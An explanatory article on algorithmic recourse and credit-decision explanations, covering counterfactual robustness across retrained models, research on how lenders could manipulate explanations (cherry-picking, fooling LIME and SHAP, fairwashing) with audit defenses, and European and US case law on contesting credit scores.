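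The method also usefully distinguishes between things an applicant can change directly, such as her bank balance, and things that change only as a result, such as her credit score. Its weak point is the causal model, which Karimi and colleagues assume is known. In the German example, they chose the arrows themselves and fitted the equations by linear regression. A lender that assumed everyone saves 30 percent of a raise would give bad advice to someone whose rent had just gone up. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) addresses cases where the causal model is uncertain.

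Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, and they had a good argument for doing so when an applicant is checking her file for errors. If a credit bureau has recorded her utilization wrongly, correcting it usually changes only that field and any figures calculated from it. She can therefore rely on a counterfactual that changes one field alone when looking for errors, but it becomes unreliable when she uses it to plan the next two years.

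### When the lender replaces the model

Those two years matter for another reason, since lenders retrain their models. Suppose the lender replaces the small model with its best-fitting additive version, which counts a short history and high utilization separately. The two models make the same decision for 12 of the 16 possible files, and each refuses three. Both refuse the applicant, but they disagree completely about which single change would help:

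| Change | Score in the original model | Score in the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 (refused) | 8.5 (refused) |
| Low utilization | 5.5 (approved) | 6.5 (refused) |
| Longer history | 5.5 (approved) | 6.5 (refused) |
| No delinquency | 6.5 (refused) | 5.5 (approved) |
| Few inquiries | 7 (refused) | 6 (approved) |

If she spends a year paying down her cards and the lender switches models in the meantime, it will refuse her again. Advice to make any two of the four changes would work under both models, but each model alone requires only one.

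Real models can give different decisions after far smaller changes. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, computed the smallest changes that would reverse its decisions, and tested them on 100 networks retrained either without a single record or from different random weights. The figures below give the share of counterfactuals that no longer reversed the decision.

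| Dataset | One record removed | New random start | Same tests, with Black and colleagues' remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41% | 56% | 0% and 7% |
| US home equity credit lines | 30% | 43% | 0% and 0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30% | 78% | 0% and 4% |

The advice an applicant receives could depend on whether one stranger's record was in the training data. This is partly because a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would lead the model to approve the applicant. The altered file barely passes, so a slight shift in the model can reverse the approval.

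Making a larger change does not reliably keep a counterfactual from failing when a neural network is retrained, because moving the file away from one boundary between approval and refusal can bring it closer to another. On the Taiwanese data, counterfactuals from a search whose changes averaged 2.65 units failed 72 percent of the time when the network was retrained from a new random start, while those from a search that averaged 0.75 failed 24 percent of the time. Black and colleagues instead look near the original counterfactual for a file that the network approves with high confidence and around which its score changes slowly. This nearly eliminated the failures, but on the German data it increased the average change from 1.33 to 3.40.

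### Advice for many models at once

Several models can be about equally accurate but treat individuals differently, which researchers call "multiplicity". *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals from one such model often fail on the others. Jabbari measured how this affects applicants, using 24 linear models trained on the German credit data and a fixed limit on how far an applicant's file could change. On average, 92.5 percent of the refused applicants tested could satisfy a given model with a change within the limit. Only 64.4 percent could satisfy every model with separate advice for each model, and 57.2 percent with a single piece of advice.

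His method treats the search as a game. One side proposes a change to the applicant's file, and the other gives more weight to the models that still reject it, so that the next proposal has to address them. When the limit on the size of the change was two and a half times as large, the method found changes that all 24 models accepted for 99.7 percent of applicants. The obstacle was therefore mostly the amount of change required, rather than a direct contradiction between the models.

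A change that works on every available model may still fail on a new one. Jabbari also computed the smallest change that would get the desired outcome from each of 12 neural networks, then tested it on 50 new networks. Across six datasets, it worked on all 50 in at most 2 percent of cases. The test is strict, since failing on one network counts as failure, but the smallest change had again stopped just past the decision boundary. *ElliCE* (2026) tries to find changes that will also work on models not yet trained, by approximating the whole region of nearly equally good models. In Jabbari's comparison on linear models, it did better than his own method on unseen models for two datasets and no better for the other four.

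Robust advice also changes what the explanation describes. If the lender tells the applicant in the small model both to lower her utilization and to clear her delinquency, the advice is sounder but explains the refusal less accurately, since lower utilization alone would have been enough. As the advice becomes more robust, it increasingly describes what generally helps applicants with lenders' models instead of why this model refused her.

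### Who should keep the advice valid?

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that robust advice harms some people. They ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets, in which people received advice from one model, followed it, and then faced a model trained on later applicants. Advice that more often still worked under the later model tended to push people toward profiles that were common among previously successful applicants, usually those of the majority group. It was also associated with larger gaps between groups in how much people had to change, especially where one group was refused more often. These are correlations across datasets and methods, with some exceptions, but they have a plausible mechanism, which is that the models' predictions agree most where the training data contain many successful applicants.

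Ganesh and colleagues would have lenders share the burden. Developers commonly train many candidate models before choosing one, so they could choose one that honors the advice they have already given. If a random new model would approve an applicant who followed her advice with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent candidates would do so is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 30 percent and ten candidates, the figure is 97 percent. In the small model, the lender would keep the original version rather than the additive one, and the applicant who paid down her cards would get her loan.

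The formula covers one person, but a lender needs one model for everybody. In their experiments, Ganesh and colleagues chose the candidate model that kept the most advice valid. This helped most when the advice had a moderate chance of remaining valid and hardly at all when the chance was close to zero. Two candidates might keep advice valid for the same number of people, but not the same people, and someone would have to choose between them. Choosing a model this way also doesn't help an applicant who improves her file and then applies to another bank.

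According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues made the simpler proposal that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender that told someone she needed to earn £45,000 would have to approve her once she did, even if its model had changed. The lender would sometimes have to lend to people its new model rates as too risky, and it would probably respond by asking for more than the old model required. But the applicant would no longer need to guess which model the lender would be using when she reapplied.

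## Can a decision-maker choose what the explanation shows?

A lender has to choose a reference, a scale or a distance measure before it can explain a refusal. It can see which reasons each choice produces before it sends the letter, so it could keep the choice that gives the most convenient ones. It could also build the model so that the explanation method gives misleading reasons.

The small model shows how easy the first would be. Suppose its second fact, high card utilization, is replaced with living in a certain neighborhood, so the model adds 4 points when someone has a short credit history and lives there. The applicant has all four facts and scores 9.5. If she lived elsewhere, she would score 5.5 and get the card.

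If the lender compares her with someone who has none of the four facts, she gets the same two-reason notice as before, which lists the delinquency and the inquiries but not her neighborhood. If the lender compares her with an approved applicant who also has a short history, the neighborhood gets 4 points and comes first. Both calculations are correct, so a lender worried about a discrimination complaint could run both and send her the notice that leaves out the neighborhood.

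### When the lender and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings for explanations. In a cooperative setting, everybody gains from an accurate explanation, as when a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A loan refusal is adversarial because the bank knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits from giving her one she can't contest.

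Bordt and colleagues point out that people's trust in explanations from human experts usually builds up over time. An expert who gives a false explanation risks losing credibility later. A refused applicant, however, may receive only one letter and has no way to test it.

Opposed interests matter more when a refusal has no single correct explanation that an outsider could look up. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is the case for complicated models, and that whoever produces the explanation controls four choices that affect it: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. They tested several of these choices on public datasets. Four attribution methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction by a tree model. On diabetes data, a linear model and a set of decision trees agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but SHAP, an attribution method,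 could explain the same prediction differently for each model. In an invented dataset with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another.

They also found that SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of a model trained on random labels. Someone who saw only the explanations might not be able to tell whether the model had learned anything.

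Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in adversarial settings. How far a lender can control an explanation depends largely on whether someone else can make the four choices. Shanklin and colleagues think that the purpose of a credit notice justifies some choices better than others, and a regulator could go further and prescribe a method and a reference. The lender would still choose the model, but it would have much less control over what the explanation shows.

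The interests of lenders and applicants also overlap more than the argument suggests. A lender gains when a promising customer learns how to qualify, and a bank that sends thousands of letters deals with its regulator repeatedly, even if each applicant hears from it only once. But these interests overlap least when the true reason could get the lender sued.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

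*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favors one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with double her income, without mentioning that she would also have received it if she had belonged to the favored group. The bank can do this because a single refusal usually has many true counterfactuals. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person.

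*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of selection precisely. All the counterfactuals that the lender's models and methods produce for an applicant are ranked by the rule the lender has adopted. The lender is cherry-picking if it sends her any but the first.

The definition is hard to enforce because the lender can change the rule after seeing the candidates. In an invented example from Hinns and colleagues, a woman has five possible counterfactuals, including these two:

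| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Facts changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her file | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
| One counterfactual | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Another | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender ranks counterfactuals by how few facts they change, it has to send the one that reveals the role of gender. If it ranks them by distance, with every field on a common scale, the other counterfactual comes first by a tiny margin. Both rules are common and reasonable, so the lender could defend either to an auditor.

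Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider that secretly withheld every counterfactual involving sex, marital status or family relationship. They used census data and ran DiCE ten times for each person with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, an auditor who reran the code could see that some of its answers were not the best available. When the provider claimed to rank by the number of changes, the auditor found no evidence of withholding among the first ten people, because so many counterfactuals tied, but found eight cases that exposed it among the first 100.

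Auditors who lack the seeds have a harder job, and they can't rely on poor-quality counterfactuals as a sign of cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one with the sensitive fields withheld and one without, and averaged the number of changes over 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the run with the fields withheld needed fewer changes. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and restricting the search can lead it to a simpler one by chance.

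Pooling their letters would help applicants only in special cases. Suppose a lender says it uses a points table that scores gender and income separately. If the lender's letters tell women that a higher income would have led to approval, and tell men that a lower one would have, its claim about the table must be false. A lender that admits to using a flexible model is much harder to catch, because such a model could produce almost any pattern.

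Even an auditor with all the code can establish only that the declared procedure produces the explanation. The lender may have tried other procedures and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the choices in advance by declaring random seeds and adopting shared standards for industries such as banking. The standards would have to be detailed, because a rule that only prefers the fewest changes can leave ties, as it did in the original small model, and the lender could still choose among the tied explanations.

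### Models that behave differently when someone examines them

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on artificial files, many of which don't resemble any real applicant's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built models that used only race or gender to decide realistic files, but used a harmless input to decide artificial ones. The explanations mostly reflected how the models treated the artificial files, so they tended to name the harmless input.

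The experiments used three public datasets and separate disguised models for LIME and SHAP. In this table, the LIME column gives the share of test cases in which the harmless input ranked first, and the SHAP column gives the share in which the disguise displaced race or gender from first place.

| Data | What decided the outcome | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions the SHAP disguise left unchanged |
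|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| 6,172 Florida defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The last column shows that a disguise can interfere with the decisions the deceiver wants to make. The disguise against LIME changed no decisions in the test data, but the one against SHAP changed the outcome for a fifth of the German applicants. Models with two harmless inputs also misled SHAP less often, in 67 percent of the defendants' cases and 71 percent of the communities'. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP's shares must add up to the whole score difference, which tends to spread the shares over several inputs.

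An examiner would gain little by adjusting the settings of the same tool. When Slack and colleagues changed LIME's weighting and the number of background profiles in SHAP, the disguises still worked on the defendants' data. Switching tools helped more, since models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, but LIME was less reliable at exposing models disguised against SHAP. Baseline Shapley also runs the model on hybrid files, so it seems to have the same weakness, although this study did not test it.

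One defense is to avoid impossible files. Sudjianto and Burakov's practice of switching balance, limit and utilization together removes some of them, though the resulting files can still be unusual in other ways. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, avoid artificial files altogether. They propose a test called AXE, which checks an explanation in three steps:

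1. Take the inputs that the explanation names as most important.
2. Find real people in the data whose values on those inputs are closest to the applicant's.
3. Use the model's decisions about those people to predict its decision about her.

The explanation scores well if such predictions are usually right. Blattner and colleagues' search for similar applicants rested on the same idea.

Rawal and colleagues recreated ten disguised models on the same three datasets. For the German credit model disguised against SHAP, explanations that named gender predicted 99 percent of the decisions, compared with 69 percent for those that named the harmless input. AXE gave the true explanation the higher score for all ten models. Two older tests, which change inputs and run the model again, were wrong half the time. These tests also use artificial files, so a disguised model can mislead them in the same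 way. The check that FinRegLab suggests to banks also changes inputs, so it is useful for finding honest mistakes but may not detect a disguise.

The perfect result comes from easy cases, since each model based its decisions on one trait and the experiment covered one kind of attack. AXE also rewards any input that predicts the model's decisions, even one the model ignores, so a lender could still hide a sensitive factor behind a harmless one that closely tracks it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defense against the same attack.

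### A fairer-looking substitute

A company can also keep its model unchanged and explain its decisions with a second model that looks fairer. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a company that answers customers' complaints of discrimination with a surrogate, in this case a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions. Many different lists can imitate a complicated model about equally well, and some treat the two groups being compared much more equally than the model does.

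They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often people receive a given prediction:

$$\bigl|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\bigr|$$

Here *ŷ* is the prediction and *s* is the person's group. Aïvodji and colleagues searched for lists with less than half the real model's gap and kept the one that best matched the model's decisions.

| Prediction | Gap in the real model | Gap in the rule list | Decisions that match |
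|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending within two years | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

In the income example, gender was the second most important input to the real model and the least important to the rule list. The second example is less convincing, because anyone who compared the rules with the real decisions would find that they disagreed in a quarter of cases.

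An individual complainant usually can't make that comparison. Aïvodji and colleagues also examined 2,634 women with an unfavorable income prediction, in cases where the model treated men and women in similar circumstances differently. For each woman, they found a separate list that gave her the same prediction as the model and showed no gap between similar men and women. A surrogate must be wrong somewhere, as Rudin argues, and a dishonest company can choose where.

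Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that these flattering lists can carry over to people outside the original group, and even to other models. As a remedy, they propose measuring how much the unfairness varies among all the surrogates that imitate a model well. A wide range means the company has plenty of room to mislead, but it doesn't prove that the company has done so. Hinns and colleagues describe another check, which compares how accurately the surrogate imitates the model for each group. A large difference is suspicious, but every imperfect surrogate shows some difference.

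Credit notices are less exposed to this problem than they were, because lenders have largely stopped using global surrogates to choose reason codes. A company could still use one to describe its model to a court or regulator.

### Cheaper advice for one group

Wachter and colleagues' search for a counterfactual explanation starts from the applicant's file and follows the slope of the model's score. It may stop at the best change nearby and miss a smaller one elsewhere, so a slightly different starting point can lead to a very different explanation.

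Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this. If an auditor ran the search on everyone's real files, they would find that the two groups needed changes of about the same size. But if the model's owner first slightly altered the favored group's files, the search found much easier changes for that group. In one example, the owner changed a man's age by half a year.

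The table gives the average distance between people's real files and the counterfactuals they received, for two of the eight combinations of dataset and search method.

| | German credit, DiCE | US communities, Wachter and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 6.31 | 35.68 |
| Favored group, real files | 6.81 | 35.31 |
| Favored group, altered files | 3.38 | 1.76 |

The disadvantaged group is women in the German data and places where most residents are Black in the communities data. In an audit of the German data, men would appear to have a slightly harder time, although the owner could offer them advice that required half as much change. Across all eight combinations, the required change fell by a factor of 1.8 to 20. The networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, so poor predictions would not have exposed them.

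Slack and colleagues tried three defenses on the communities data. Adding random noise to the file before the search almost removed the advantage, leaving a reduction of 1.2 times, but the network's accuracy fell from about 81 percent to 75.3 percent. Letting the search change fewer fields also helped, with little loss of accuracy. Using a network with a quarter as many parameters made the owner less able to manipulate the explanations, but its accuracy was only 72 percent.

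A search that always found the nearest file the model would approve would solve the problem more directly, because starting from an altered file could then never produce an easier change. The kind of solver that Jabbari uses can in principle guarantee this for decision trees. The 2021 experiments covered only neural networks and searches without that guarantee.

Checking the actual letters would also help. The owner bases its advice to the favored group on altered files, so an auditor who recalculated that advice from the real files would get different results.

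### Testing the decisions instead

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can check explanations shouldn't bother with them. To check whether an explanation fits the model, she must be able to run the model, and then she can test it for discrimination directly. For example, she could compare how often it approves men and women in her own set of applicants.

This is a strong argument against relying on SHAP to find discrimination. The disguised German credit models were built to decide by gender, so simply comparing men's and women's approval rates on realistic files would reveal a large gap, whatever the explanations showed. The same test would expose the fairwashed rule lists, because the gap would remain in the real decisions.

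But comparing approval rates doesn't tell an applicant why the lender refused her or whether it relied on a mistake in her file, so she still needs her own reasons, and somebody still needs to check them. Bordt and colleagues also concede that researchers don't yet know how much an examiner can establish by running a model, and that a thorough examination would take a lot of staff and money. They say that if society is unwilling to leave lenders any discretion, it should forbid opaque models and require ones that people can read. They knew of no research on whether readable models are more reliable when the explainer has a motive to mislead.

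### Proving how an explanation was computed

A lender could also show the examiner one model and use another on applicants. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this without making the lender reveal its model.

The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Outsiders can't read the model from the commitment, but the lender can't later swap in a different one. With each decision, the lender sends the applicant a zero-knowledge proof. Her software uses the proof to verify that the lender used the committed model for her decision and correctly ran the declared version of LIME on it, without learning anything else about the model.

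LIME relies on random samples, so a lender might rerun it until it gave a result the lender liked. To prevent this, the applicant's software supplies part of the number that determines the samples. This addresses one of the hidden choices that worry Hinns and colleagues.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, two of them about credit. For a neural network, the lender's server took up to about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A variant that explains the nearest point where the decision changes took nearly five minutes. These times might be acceptable for a letter that arrives days later, but the models were small. The networks had two layers of 16 units, and the tree models had five or six trees, while real credit models can have hundreds.

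The proof guarantees only that the lender followed the declared procedure, which may be a poor one. A proof would not have improved LIME's weak results on Blattner and colleagues' complicated models. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a lender from training a model to produce misleading explanations. Preventing this would require a proof of how the lender trained the model, and other researchers are developing such proofs.

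*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact SHAP values for neural networks, or limits within which they must lie, instead of estimating them. It can therefore expose a bad estimate, but a disguised model's exact SHAP values would still point to the harmless input.

### Have lenders done this?

None of these studies documents a real lender that disguised its model, fairwashed it, or picked its settings to hide a reason. The researchers simulated dishonest companies, usually with public datasets and models much cruder than a lender would use. The CFPB found in 2025 that some auto lenders had not validated the reasons they gave, but this is not evidence that they tried to deceive anyone.

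The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that lenders don't manipulate explanations. A disguised model would leave traces in code and training records, and its makers would run a serious legal risk. Choosing a convenient reference would leave much less evidence, because an honest lender might use the same one for good reasons. Manipulation is therefore more likely through ordinary settings like this than through a disguised model. Cryptographic proofs would do little to prevent it, because a lender can try different settings before committing to any. A regulator could remove that choice by prescribing the reference.

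## How can a person contest a stated reason?

A refused applicant has only the lender's letter to work from, while an auditor can ask for the lender's code. How she can contest the stated reason depends on what she thinks went wrong. The data may be false, for instance because the delinquency in her file belongs to someone with a similar name. The letter may give a reason that did not actually affect the decision. Or the reason may have affected the decision but be unlawful or unfair, for example if the lender marked her down for her neighborhood. Wrong data are the easiest of these problems to correct, and a false reason is the hardest to prove because the evidence is inside the lender's model.

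### Correcting the file

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal in the US, the lender has to name the company that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy if she asks that company within 60 days of receiving the notice, according to Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide. The company may not be one of the three big bureaus. For example, a bank that won't open a checking account may have relied on a ChexSystems report, which the applicant won't see if she orders only her three national credit reports.

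The guide uses the example of an applicant whose notice lists balances that are too high compared with her credit limits. She checks each balance and limit in her credit report against her card statements. If a limit is wrong, she disputes that one field and encloses her evidence. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it can't verify. Checking the limits this way would reveal the unreported credit limit described earlier. A correction wouldn't reverse the refusal, so she would have to apply again.

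She should check the whole report for errors, because the most important error may be in something the letter doesn't mention. In the small model, for example, the two-reason notice left out her utilization.

Such errors are common enough to be worth looking for. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, about 1,000 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. About one in five got at least one report corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty moved to a better risk category. Because participants had help, the study is better evidence of how many files contain errors than of how many people would find them alone. Much less is known about how many refused applicants understand their notice or act on it.

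A dispute with a credit bureau can only correct the credit report. Credit Plainly warns readers not to dispute an accurate debt or a lender's minimum income, because the bureau can't change either. If the stated reason is income, the mistake is probably in the application, and the applicant has to raise it with the lender.

### Suing over the letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lets an applicant sue a lender whose notice breaks the rules. She can claim her losses, her legal costs, and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A notice that is too vague may be all the evidence she needs, but if it is specific and false, she has to find out what the real reasons were.

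The best-known case on this point is *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1983. The finance company had turned down a car buyer and told him by letter that his credit references were insufficient. The court held that this explanation was inadequate because it did not convey what the company had actually found lacking in his credit record, even though the wording came from the government's sample list. The lawsuit had given the buyer the company's own account of its decision, which he could compare with the letter.

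With a modern model, the equivalent evidence would be the applicant's input file, the model itself and the settings of the explanation method, and she would need an expert to run them. Even then, she might not be able to show that the letter ranked the reasons wrongly, because the lender and her expert could each do a correct Shapley calculation and get a different top reason. She would have a much better case if the letter named something the model never used, or named her income when the model had scored her profession.

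The CFPB's circulars on complex models would have helped with that last argument, but the bureau has withdrawn them. NCLC (2025) advises consumers' lawyers to use them anyway. The bureau withdrew 67 documents at once so that it could review them, and did not say that any particular interpretation was wrong. Under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, but they may still draw on an agency's reasoning. A lawyer can therefore borrow a circular's argument, or cite the circular and mention the withdrawal. NCLC notes that courts still occasionally cite a Federal Trade Commission commentary withdrawn in 2011.

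This seems right, but NCLC advocates for one side. A judge who finds the circular unconvincing can ignore it, and the agency that wrote it no longer plans to prioritize enforcing it.

### What she can't learn from one letter

A letter shows the applicant one set of facts about herself and one outcome. Suppose her lender's model ignores recent inquiries and instead adds the 2.5 points because of her neighborhood. She would still get 9.5 points and be refused, and the lender could send her the same letter. To notice the difference, she would have to change her number of recent inquiries, keep everything else the same, and have the lender score her again.

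Reapplying later is a poor substitute, because it can mislead her in either direction. Under the original model, if the bureau deletes a mistaken delinquency and she applies again, she scores 6.5 points and is refused again. She may conclude that the delinquency was never a real reason, although it was worth 3 points. If instead her inquiries drop off the report and she also pays down her cards, her score falls to 3 and she gets the card. She may credit the inquiries, since the letter named them, but paying down her cards would have been enough alone, and the change in inquiries would not. A real lender may also have changed its model or cutoff in the meantime.

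### A score can be a decision

European law lets a person ask for a fuller explanation. The question of whom to ask reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after Germany's main credit bureau. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which elements it had counted or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

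That left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The duty to explain the logic applies to automated decisions, and SCHUFA could say it had made none. The bank had made one, but banks generally don't know how a bureau calculates a score. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled on December 7, 2023 that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU said a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. Under the ruling, such scores are unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden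 court had serious doubts about whether Germany's law on scoring qualified.

### An explanation that contradicted the refusal

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed very good credit standing, and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

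Unusually, CK had evidence that something was wrong, because she had two results that didn't match. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. But when she tried to enforce that judgment, Vienna's city authorities decided that the company had already complied, although it had told her nothing new.

The next court appointed an expert to work out what she would need. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To check that this information was accurate, she would also need a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, because a single letter doesn't show how the rule treats different data.

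On February 27, 2025, the CJEU confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation, but the explanation it described was quite different from the expert's list. The company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, since most people couldn't follow it. The CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The company also had to explain why the real result differed from the one it had sent her.

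The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. But a short explanation that a customer can understand usually won't contain enough for her to check it, and the material she would need to check it is too long and technical to serve as the explanation.

The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets offers a partial way around this. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data if it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same rule applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority could use the material to verify the explanation. The CJEU addressed only the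 weighing of interests, but an official who has the real calculation could at least notice a false account of it.

### A person who only presses the button

A company might try to avoid these duties by having an employee confirm each decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated. It reached a similar view of some of Ola's practices, including automatic deductions from drivers' earnings. The court required both companies to explain the main criteria behind such decisions and the role those criteria played, and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to tell the drivers nothing.

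A refused borrower may benefit from asking what the reviewer did. If the reviewer saw only the score and always agreed with it, the refusal may still count as automated.

### What courts have required since

OQ's case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled on November 19, 2025, more than seven years after she was refused a €5,000 loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she had no negative payment entries and that SCHUFA scored her at 85.96 percent on a model built for that lender, a result classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The court held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain how changes in her data would alter it, and say why 85.96 percent was so bad. SCHUFA could keep its formula and its statistical comparison groups secret. The court allowed an appeal against its ruling.

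A regional court in Bavaria had ruled similarly that April. It required an explanation of which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding it (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then decided four SCHUFA cases on October 21, 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one in which a man had received a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent out about him over twelve months. The table rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". For inquiries by the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and nothing in the letter explained the difference.

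SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden. But the written reasons favor the claimants on several points. If a score determined a decision, SCHUFA has to explain how it arrived at each rating, how it weighted the types of data, and why scores for the same person differed so widely. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges rejected the general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm.

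They also found part of the Dresden order too vague to uphold. That part told SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly". Yet American lenders routinely use the term "principal reasons", which is hardly more precise. A list of weights would also describe some models badly, because one factor's weight can depend on another factor, as it does in the first row of the small model.

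The larger dispute was over proof. Claimants are owed an explanation only if someone relied heavily on the score in a decision that hurt them, but they can't see how a bank decides. The Federal Court of Justice therefore accepted indirect evidence. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavorable decision at around the same time, courts should presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. Six higher regional courts had required more proof. Three weeks before the ruling, Janal (2026) had criticized the German case law in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. The title refers to what is roughly a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the EU principle that rights must work in practice. The Federal Court of Justice based its presumption on that EU principle.

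Austria's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires a concrete decision. On June 11, 2026, it overturned a ruling in favor of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had thought it enough that the score could have influenced how he was allowed to pay, without finding that it did.

These cases don't cover someone who wants to check her score before applying for a mortgage. SCHUFA says it calculates a general "base score" only for consumers' own information and never sends it to lenders. If the Dresden court finds this is true, SCHUFA won't have to explain the base score under the data protection rules. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), warns against dismissing the judgments as about an old scoring model, because she thinks they set a dangerous precedent.

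A complaint to a regulator can be cheaper than a lawsuit, and it sometimes works. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to give a customer comprehensible reasons for the automated rejection of a credit card application, according to its announcement, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. Hamburg's authority, HmbBfDI (2025), fined a financial company €492,000 after automated decisions rejected several card applicants with good credit and the company did not adequately explain why. Both announcements describe missing or inadequate explanations, and neither describes a regulator rerunning a model and finding that a clear explanation was false.

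### When the true reason is the problem

An applicant may also accept that the letter gives the real reason but object to that reason. In the US, a credit bureau can't help her with this, and ECOA can help only if the reason amounts to illegal discrimination. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 on a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. But the CFPB currently reads ECOA as requiring intent to discriminate, and a truthful letter citing her rental history would not prove intent. She would need internal documents or evidence of how the lender treated other people. Some other laws still allow claims based on unequal outcomes, so her options depend heavily on the type of loan and her home state.

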